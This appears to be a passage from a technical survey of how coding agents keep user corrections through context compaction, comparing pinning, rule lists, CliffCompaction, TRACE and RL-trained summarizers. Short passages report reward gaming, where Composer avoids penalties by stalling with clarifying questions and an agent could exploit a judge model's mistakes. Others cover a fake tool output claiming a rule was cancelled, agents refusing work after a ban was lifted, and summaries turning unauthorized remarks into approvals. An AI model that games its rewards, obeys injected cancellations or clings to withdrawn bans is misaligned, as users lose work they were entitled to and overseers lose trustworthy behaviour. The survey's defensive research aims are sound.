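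Every instruction inserted in the test's main setup began with "For the rest of this session", which made it easy for the extractor to judge whether the instruction lasts. A correction like "Use employee_id, not id" gives no such clue. The extractor's prompt also excludes "one-off corrections", instructions for the current task, and background facts that don't imply a rule, and a user's correction could look like any of these. Someone adapting the extractor for a coding agent should probably reverse its default and record a correction unless it clearly applies only once.

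That would produce more false entries, and Wang and colleagues do not report their rate. A list full of finished requests could mislead the agent and waste space.

### Pinning

Pinning stores the rule in its original words. In Chen's version, the harness puts the rule in a protected area, restores it after every compaction, and checks that the new context still implies it. The pinned text averaged about 47 tokens. Twenty rules of that length would take up about 940 tokens, or 0.1% of a million-token window.

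The seven models broke a rule in 30% of runs after ordinary compaction, but in none of the 189 runs with pinning. A larger set of runs with five of the models also produced no violations. Adding 15 unrelated rules to the pinned text made no difference.

A protected rule could make an agent too cautious, so Chen also tested requests that the rules allowed, such as emailing a colleague inside the company. Agents completed 99% of these requests when the rule was pinned and 90% when it was in the ordinary, uncompacted context. Each figure comes from 84 runs on three models.

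Pinning can only protect a rule that the harness has identified and can quote. Chen's scenarios each centered on one clearly worded rule, so they provide little evidence about whether a harness can find corrections in a long conversation. Chen also found that a simpler method, keeping the oldest and newest messages, prevented every violation. This worked because the rule came at the start, and it would not protect a correction made in the middle of a session.

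A correction's exact wording can be unclear on its own. If the software pins "No, do it the way I said before", the agent can't interpret it once compaction has removed the earlier instruction. The extractor's one-sentence version would be clearer if it correctly resolved the reference, but it might drop an exception. Storing both takes little space, and the extractor already saves a quotation with each entry.

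### Different treatment for different kinds of text

Zerhoudi and colleagues go further with Knowledge Triage, which sorts all the agent's stored knowledge into five types and compresses each differently. The right-hand column gives an example of how a user's message to a coding agent might fit each type:

| Type | Treatment | Possible user message |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Constraint | Keep word for word | "Leave the migrations folder alone." |
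| Procedure | Keep word for word | "Run the linter, then the tests, before each commit." |
| Belief | Shorten | "The id values change whenever we re-import the data." |
| Preference | Shorten or merge | "Make the error messages friendlier." |
| Event | Reduce to a placeholder | "That test failed yesterday too." |

By default, a language model classifies each item by estimating whether removing it could make some action unsafe. This method catches 90% of rules phrased as facts, while asking the model directly for each item's type catches 62%. Each item is classified only once, which takes 0.88 seconds. Compaction then follows fixed steps without calling a model.

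The harness can compact safely only if the word-for-word material fits. The minimum budget is the combined length of all constraints and procedures:

B_min = Σ length(i), for every item i that is a constraint or a procedure

For example, 40 constraints of 30 tokens and ten procedures of 100 tokens require 2,200 tokens. If the budget is smaller, the system reports that compaction is unsafe instead of cutting rules without warning. It also reduces each constraint to a short form, such as "never" plus the forbidden action, and checks that this form appears in the output. If it doesn't, the system restores the original constraint or reports a failure.

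This check mattered most for the 1.4% of instruction files in the sample that were especially dense with rules and procedures. With the check, the system reported 28% of these files as unsafe and kept every constraint in the rest. Without it, the system silently dropped an average of 57% of their constraints.

When the researchers compressed instruction files to a half, a quarter and a tenth of their length, Knowledge Triage retained 100%, 95% and 80% of constraints, while the best language-model summaries retained 53%, 39% and 24%. After five rounds of halving, Knowledge Triage still retained 96%. However, the score counts only constraints that the classifier recognized, and the system copies exactly those, so a result near 100% is mostly a consequence of the design. If the classifier misses a rule, the system doesn't protect it and the score doesn't count its loss.

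Agents also completed more tasks after Knowledge Triage than after the system simply cut their customer-service policy in half. With a shop's policy, they completed 37.7% of tasks after Knowledge Triage and 29.2% after the cut. With an airline's policy, the figures were 26.5% and 15.4%, though agents with the full policy completed 34.2%.

The paper's definition of a constraint can miss user corrections. Nobody is in danger if the agent uses id instead of employee_id, so the classifier might label that correction a belief or a preference. At 50% compression, the system kept only about half of the items of either type. The paper's example of a preference, "Use 2-space indentation", is a typical user correction. A coding agent should therefore keep user corrections word for word whatever their type, which takes up little room.

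### Clearing tool output and saving the transcript

Two other designs leave the summarizer alone and change what surrounds it. Salle and colleagues tested both against ordinary summaries in OpenCode.

The method described earlier, which clears old tool output before summarizing, ran only when it would free at least 20,000 tokens. With it, PaperBench scores for all the models stayed close to those with summaries alone. Clearing only postpones the risk of losing corrections until the next summary.

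For transcript offloading, the harness saved the complete message history to a file before each compaction and included the file's location in the summary. Nothing was permanently lost, but no model did measurably better. The two models with million-token windows scored about the same on PaperBench, while GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The comparison measured task scores, so offloading might still help agents follow instructions.

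As with Cursor's searchable history, the file helps only if the agent looks in it. The harness could search the user's earlier messages instead. For example, before the agent writes to the migrations folder, the harness could look for "migrations" in those messages and show the agent any matches. User messages make up a small part of the transcript, so the search would be quick. It would miss a correction such as "Leave that folder alone", which doesn't name the folder. None of the studies here tested such a search.

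### CliffCompaction

Nguyen, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *CliffCompaction*, do without summaries altogether. Their method shortens the old conversation by fixed rules:

- Drop any tool output longer than 500 characters.
- Reduce each tool call to a short description, such as the command or file path.
- Cut each of the agent's written thoughts to 300 characters.
- Keep the system prompt, the user's first message and the most recent turns in full.

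When the context fills up again, the harness discards the previous shortened block and applies the same rules to what has happened since. If L₁ and L₂ are the two stretches of work and C is compression, the second compaction produces C(L₂), whereas ordinary summarization produces C(C(L₁) + L₂). No text is compressed twice, so errors don't build up, but anything from L₁ survives only if the agent mentioned it again during L₂.

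In two tests, agents solved more coding tasks with CliffCompaction than with summaries. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, Kimi K2.6 solved 61.4% of tasks with CliffCompaction at 16,000 tokens, compared with 55.5% with summaries and 59.2% without compaction. The average cost per task was $0.19 with CliffCompaction, $0.26 with summaries and $0.40 without compaction. In Claude Code, with contexts peaking at about 45,000 tokens, GLM 5.3 Flash solved 76.7% of tasks with CliffCompaction and 71.0% with the built-in summaries.

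Nguyen and colleagues also counted how often agents reopened files they had already read. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports, CliffCompaction added about five such reads per task, while summaries added about two. The researchers argue that an agent rereads the source when it finds an obvious gap, but a plausible summary gives it no apparent reason to check. Rereading files can't recover corrections that exist only in the conversation.

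The CliffCompaction paper is unclear about how long the method keeps a user's later messages. According to its text, user directives remain in full for two compaction windows, but the published algorithm copies only the agent's text and short tool outputs from older turns, so it would drop a correction as soon as it was no longer recent. Either way, a correction from early in a long session eventually disappears. A harness could combine CliffCompaction with a separate list of corrections, which would add few tokens.

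### Judging summaries by what the agent does next

The designs above are meant to preserve text. TRACE, the method in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, instead searches for a summarization prompt that leads the agent to behave well afterward, without retraining any model. *TRACE and the Context Compression Instability Problem*, an article for Codex users, describes the steps in detail, but it credits Chen's pinning paper to the wrong researchers, so its figures may also be unreliable.

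At each compaction, TRACE makes the kind of paired runs described earlier, some from the full history and some from the summary, each at most five actions long. TRACE counts the actions that the environment rejects and those that repeat earlier work, and calculates the extra burden from compaction:

ΔG = average count with the summary − average count with the full history

Another model then uses pairs of good and bad summaries to propose new versions of the summarization prompt. TRACE keeps the version that most often lets the agent solve a task in both of two attempts. The second attempt matters because compaction makes agents less consistent. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* found that smaller context windows lowered reliability across runs much more than they lowered the chance of solving a task at least once.

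According to the article, the agent solved 71.4% of AppWorld tasks with OpenClaw's prompt, 77.1% with the improved prompt, and 85.7% without compaction. AppWorld simulates applications such as email and shopping, and no user corrects the agent during the tasks.

TRACE could also count violations of a correction, but the correction would rarely apply within five actions. The test would need to put the agent in a situation where it does, as Chen's final requests did.

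Running TRACE during a user's session could also require up to 50 extra actions per compaction, with five runs on each side, and the harness can't rewind an outside service the way it can a simulation. *Does an Agent's History Tell You When Compaction Will Hurt?* (2026) uses the same data to test whether the agent's earlier actions can predict a harmful compaction, and reports only a modest effect.

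The article suggests a lighter-weight live check, a hook that warns the agent when it repeats an earlier tool call. As written, the hook would also warn when the agent reruns the tests after fixing a bug. It would miss some violations too, because an agent that has lost a correction may violate it with a command it has never used before.

### How a list keeps a withdrawn rule alive

People change their minds during a long session. A design that preserves every correction perfectly can therefore preserve the wrong ones. Suppose a user sends these messages over several hours:

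- Message 12: "Leave the migrations folder alone."
- Message 31: "The database team approved the index, so you can add one migration for it."
- Message 45: "We own the migrations now. Edit them whenever you need to."

The extractor from Wang and colleagues would probably turn message 12 into the entry "Do not change the migrations folder." It would probably skip message 31 as an instruction for the current task. It might record message 45 as a lasting permission, or skip it because it doesn't restrict anything. Either way, the first entry would stay, because the extractor only adds to the list. Wang and colleagues say a constraint ends when the user revises or revokes it, but their extractor has no step for this.

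If the extractor skips the permission in message 45, the agent refuses to edit a migration after the next compaction. The user explains again that the edit is allowed, and the agent goes ahead. Another compaction removes that explanation, and the harness restores the ban. If the extractor records the permission, the list contains both statements, and the agent has to determine that the later one applies.

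This could do harm, since models given an outdated list of active rules usually followed it in the experiment described earlier. Pinned rules might be just as hard to cancel. When Chen inserted a tool output falsely claiming that a pinned rule had been cancelled, agents broke the rule in only 2% of runs. Resisting a false cancellation is good, but Chen didn't test whether agents would accept a real one from the user.

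### What an entry needs to record

A list that can handle changes needs more than the text of each rule. For the session above, it could look like this:

| Entry | User's words | Source | Scope | Status | Replaced by |
| -: | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 1 | "Leave the migrations folder alone." | User, message 12 | All files in migrations/ | Withdrawn | 3 |
| 2 | "…you can add one migration for it." | User, message 31 | One migration, for the index | Used | – |
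| 3 | "Edit them whenever you need to." | User, message 45 | All files in migrations/ | Active | – |

After each user message, a model would compare the message with the active entries and choose to add an entry, replace or withdraw one, record an exception, or do nothing. At compaction, the harness would restore only the active entries and keep the others on disk.

Recording the **source** of each correction prevents a comment in a file or a tool output from cancelling what the user said. It would also help with the problem in Chu's study, where summaries turned unauthorized remarks into approvals. A link to the original message lets the user or the agent check what a vague entry meant.

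A correction's **scope** shows whether a later instruction is an exception to it or contradicts it. If the user first says "Use employee_id, not id" and later "Use id in the audit log", both instructions can apply, because the second covers only the audit log. A harness that always followed the newest message would discard the first instruction everywhere. When two instructions conflict and cover the same files, the agent should ask the user which to follow.

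The **status** and **replaced by** fields record when a rule has been withdrawn or replaced, which the extractor cannot do. They also create a new risk that a model will misread a message and withdraw a rule the user still wants. The harness could reduce this risk by telling the user whenever it withdraws an entry. Indirect changes, like the one that made the weekly email unnecessary in the constructed session, would still be difficult to handle.

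Even a correct list may not override an incorrect summary, as Chu's test with planted approvals showed. So the summarizer should also receive the current list, with an instruction not to restate any rule the list marks as withdrawn.

### Which designs handle changes

None of the systems described here records whether a rule is still active or what replaced it. Zerhoudi and colleagues' system comes closest to recording a rule's scope and source. It stores the topics each rule applies to and gives more weight to rules from the developer than to those from the user or a tool.

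In a test of the scope field, the system split 200 instruction files into parts by topic, and 40% of the files ended up with at least one part that was missing a rule that applied to it. Copying each rule into every part it covered fixed all of these cases and added an average of 14.5% to the length. A coding agent could similarly bring back a correction when it returns to the files the correction concerns.

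| Design | What happens to a withdrawn rule | How it handles scope | Tested on changed instructions |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Extra sentence in the prompt | The summarizer may drop or revive it | The summarizer decides | No |
| User messages copied unchanged | Stays, along with its withdrawal, until it drops out | In the user's words | No |
| Extractor's list | Stays | In a one-sentence rewrite | No |
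| Pinning | Stays | In the rule's own words | Only with false cancellations |
| Knowledge Triage | Stays | Stores a list of topics | No |
| Saved transcript | Stays in the file, along with its withdrawal | In the user's words | No |
| CliffCompaction | Drops out, like rules that still apply | No special treatment | No |
| TRACE | Depends on the summary | The summarizer decides | No |

Salle and colleagues say compaction research still needs harder tests, including sessions in which the user's instructions change. Such a test would have to count both how often the agent breaks a rule that still applies and how often it obeys one the user has withdrawn. Counting only the first error would favor a list that keeps every correction, even withdrawn ones. Chen's runs with permitted requests offer a model for measuring the second error. A researcher could have a simulated user correct the agent,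 change or withdraw the correction, let the session compact several times, and then request something that only the old version forbids.

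## Training models to summarize their own sessions

A company that trains its own model can also teach it to write better summaries, and several now do this with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, and a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat what it wrote in high-scoring attempts and less likely to repeat what it wrote in low-scoring ones.

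### How Cursor trains Composer

Cursor trains Composer in the same harness its customers use, with compaction switched on. Cassano and Rush describe each training attempt as follows:

1. Composer works on a coding task until its context reaches a fixed length.
2. It writes a summary, as it does in the product.
3. Composer continues from the summary. If the context fills up again, it writes another one, and on hard tasks it often does so several times.
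4. At the end, Cursor scores the result. That one score applies to everything Composer wrote during the attempt, including the summaries.

If a summary omits a critical file path, the attempt will probably fail, and training makes such summaries less likely, so nobody has to specify in advance what a good summary contains. But the method is crude, because a bad summary gets full credit if the attempt succeeds anyway.

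### The comparison with a prompted summarizer

Cassano and Rush compared Composer's summaries with those from a carefully tuned prompt. The prompt was thousands of tokens long, with nearly a dozen sections on what to preserve. Its summaries averaged more than 5,000 tokens, about five times as long as Composer's. They report that Composer's method halved "the error from compaction" in tests that triggered compaction at 80,000 and at 40,000 tokens.

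They don't define the error they say was halved. The test was CursorBench, a set of tasks from Cursor engineers' own coding sessions. A news article by Ullah gives the scores as 47.9 against 46.7 with the 80,000-token trigger and 47.3 against 44.3 with the 40,000-token one, so the share of failed tasks didn't halve. The claim makes sense if "error" means the points lost compared with a run without compaction, which would have had to score about 49 or 50. Ullah's article wrongly describes the token saving as a comparison with full-context processing, so its scores may not be reliable either.

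The error concerns task scores, so a summary that lost a user's instruction would count as an error only if the loss lowered the score.

The *Doom* task, whose summary was described earlier, shows what this training can achieve. An early version of Composer worked for 170 turns and solved a problem that several powerful models had failed to solve. Its summary kept both the instruction not to strip the compiled program and the reason for it, which is that the simulated processor finds the program's starting point in the part that stripping removes. However, ignoring that instruction would have made the task fail.

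According to the same summary, Composer had also rewritten parts of vm.js, the simulator that the user had supplied. Nobody had forbidden this, but a user who was watching might have objected. A summary would then have had to preserve the user's instruction, even though the program could run without it.

### Academic methods

*Beyond the Context Window* (Lu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains tool use and summarization together, much as Cursor does. The trained agents succeeded more often at function calling and search tasks without needing a longer context. On complex searches, they improved further when allowed more rounds of summarization than in training.

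*CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to coding agents. To show how much summaries matter, the researchers changed only the summarizer, and the same agent solved between 49.0% and 55.5% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks, depending on the summarizer. The developers of the open GLM-5.2 model used the CompactionRL method.

They also separated the effect of practicing with compaction from that of rewarding the summaries. These are the shares of tasks that GLM-4.5-Air solved:

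| Training | SWE-bench Verified sample | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
| :- | -: | -: |
| No reinforcement learning | 59.8% | 21.3% |
| With compaction, summaries not rewarded | 64.5% | 21.7% |
| With compaction, summaries rewarded | 66.4% | 26.2% |

Rewarding the summaries made them longer and more detailed over the course of training. Without that reward, they became shorter.

In CompactionRL, text from early in a session gets less credit or blame than text near the end. The formula is

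adjusted credit = (γλ)ᴺ × local credit

where N is the number of tokens the model wrote after that segment and γλ is slightly below 1. This improved results, but it means that an early summary would get little blame for losing a correction that the agent violates much later, even if the reward counted the violation.

Other researchers let the model choose when to compact. In *Self-Sum*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) make summarizing one of the agent's actions. They first train the agent on examples, then use reinforcement learning to improve when it summarizes and what it includes, while discouraging unnecessary summaries. The trained agent summarizes sparingly, so it should have fewer chances to lose a correction.

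*Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes SelfCompact, a method that involves no training. At intervals, the harness shows the model a short checklist. The model should compact if it has finished a subtask or is converging on an answer, and wait if it is in the middle of a derivation or stuck. It must justify its choice by quoting evidence from its own work. Compared with no compaction, SelfCompact raised scores by up to 18.1 points on competition mathematics and by 5 to 9 points on web research, where it also cost 30–70% less.

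A badly timed summary can undo progress. When one small model summarized at fixed intervals, 40% of the changes between right and wrong answers were from right to wrong. The checklist recommends compacting at the end of a subtask, but that may be a risky time for user corrections because they can look like solved problems.

In *AutoCompact*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a coding agent to make this choice. A stronger model first corrected the agent's compaction decisions, summaries and next actions, and the agent learned from 1,052 corrected runs. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if the final code passed the tests and 0 otherwise. After training, the agent solved 39.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, up from 30.4%.

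The reinforcement learning stage also cut the share of summaries missing important task information from 3.1% to 0.2%, according to a keyword check, although the reward never scored the summaries. So a reward for passing tests can teach a model to keep what the task needs. But AutoCompact always keeps the original task text unchanged, so its summaries didn't have to preserve the user's instructions.

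### What OpenAI and Cognition disclose

OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) introduced the company's first model "natively trained" to work across several context windows through compaction. OpenAI reports that the model worked on some tasks for more than 24 hours. The training included code review, front-end work and other software engineering tasks, along with unspecified tasks meant to make the model a better collaborator in Codex. OpenAI doesn't describe the reward used in training.

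GPT-5.3-Codex, a later model in the Codex line, lost more rules on ProgramBench than the other two models tested. The test ran in OpenCode with written summaries, not in Codex, so the model may have been working under conditions it wasn't trained for. The result therefore may not show whether training for long tasks teaches a model to preserve rules.

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, uses a similar approach. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that learns to summarize its work and resume from the summary, with a length penalty that encourages concise output. Its successor, described in *Introducing SWE-2* (Cognition, 2026), builds on the same training recipe.

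### What the reward can measure

These training setups suggest a problem for user corrections, although no experiment has tested it. In the constructed session, the user told the agent to leave the migrations folder alone. Suppose that session were a training task and the reward depended only on whether the leave report passed its tests. The incentive to keep the rule in the summary would be

average reward when the summary keeps the rule − average reward when it omits the rule

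If the tests don't check the migrations folder, the difference is about zero. It could be negative, because an agent that has lost the rule can add an index for the slow query and might pass a speed test more often. A length penalty that covered summaries would also slightly lower the reward for including the rule.

By contrast, if the tests include the re-import test suggested earlier, an agent that forgets the correction about employee_id and goes back to id fails, so training favors summaries that preserve the correction. A reward based on tests therefore helps preserve corrections about what the code must do, but does little to preserve those about how the agent should work or what it should leave alone.

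Even without an incentive to keep such rules, the model may do so because it learned to respect user instructions in other training, and a habit of writing detailed summaries could help preserve them. Composer's reward also covers more than tests. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists correctness, succinctness and good engineering practice, with further rewards for coding style and communication. Some of these could penalize an agent for ignoring a user's correction, but the report lists no specific reward for obeying corrections.

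### Whether anyone corrects the agent during training

None of the published descriptions of simulated training mentions a user who corrects the agent partway through a task. In CompactionRL, for example, the history consists of a system prompt, one user instruction, and then only the agent's actions and their results.

Some of Composer's training tasks could begin with user corrections already in the conversation, because Cursor includes past user messages in the prompt. Cursor also tests how well the model handles interruptions and user feedback in the middle of a task, but describes this as an evaluation, not as training. OpenAI's collaborator tasks might include corrections too.

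The clearest exception is training on real use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor turns customers' reactions into rewards and can release an updated model every five hours. In a trial with Composer 1.5, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. This kind of reward can reflect an agent's repeated error if the user complains about it.

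However, it probably provides little training on compaction. Jackson and colleagues say that most interactions are still fairly short, so few are likely to include a compaction. They don't explain whether a complaint lowers the score of an earlier summary. The user also has to notice the mistake and react to it, and an unwanted file in the migrations folder could go unnoticed for days.

### A reward that counts repeated mistakes

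A training task could work like the test proposed earlier, with a simulated user who corrects the agent before compaction. Here the correction stays in force, and the agent later gets an easy opportunity to repeat the mistake. A simple reward would be

R = T − wV

where T is 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise, V is the number of times the agent repeats the corrected error, and w is the penalty for each repetition.

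Composer's training compares several attempts at the same task and favors those that score above the group's average. Here are four hypothetical attempts with w = 0.5:

| Attempt | Rule in summary | Agent edits migrations | Tests pass | Score relative to average, tests only | Score relative to average, with penalty |
| -: | :- | :- | :- | -: | -: |
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | +0.25 | +0.375 |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | +0.25 | −0.125 |
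| 3 | No | No | Yes | +0.25 | +0.375 |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | −0.75 | −0.625 |

Training on test results alone reinforces the second attempt's summary as much as the first's, while adding the penalty discourages the second. The third summary also lost the rule but still gets credit, because the agent happened not to need it. To reduce the effect of such luck, training would need many attempts, or tasks in which an agent without the rule nearly always makes the mistake.

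A single violation may also have little effect on the score of a very long attempt. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes this problem with invalid tool calls. Cursor inserts a short hint where the model went wrong, sees how the hint changes the model's output, and trains the model to respond that way without the hint. The same method could work for summaries, with a hint such as "The user's rule about the migrations folder still applies" placed just before Composer writes the summary. Cursor has used the method for coding style and communication, but doesn't mention using it for summaries.

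Trainers could instead score the summary directly. Li, Hou and colleagues decided against this because a hand-designed measure may not reflect which details turn out to be useful. *SUMONE* (2026) avoids the need for such a measure by hiding parts of a session and using their reconstruction as the training signal. If the hidden part were a user's correction, a summary that omitted it should score badly even if the tests passed. But this method could also reward a summary for keeping a correction that the user had since withdrawn.

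A penalty for repeated errors has a similar weakness, since an agent can avoid it by doing less. When Composer was trained on real use, it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Training tasks would therefore also need cases in which the user lifts the ban and the agent has to edit the folder to succeed.

Jackson and colleagues point out that simulating the user is harder than simulating the computer. Real corrections are also often vague. Where no fixed check is possible, another model would have to judge the result, and the agent could learn to exploit that model's mistakes.
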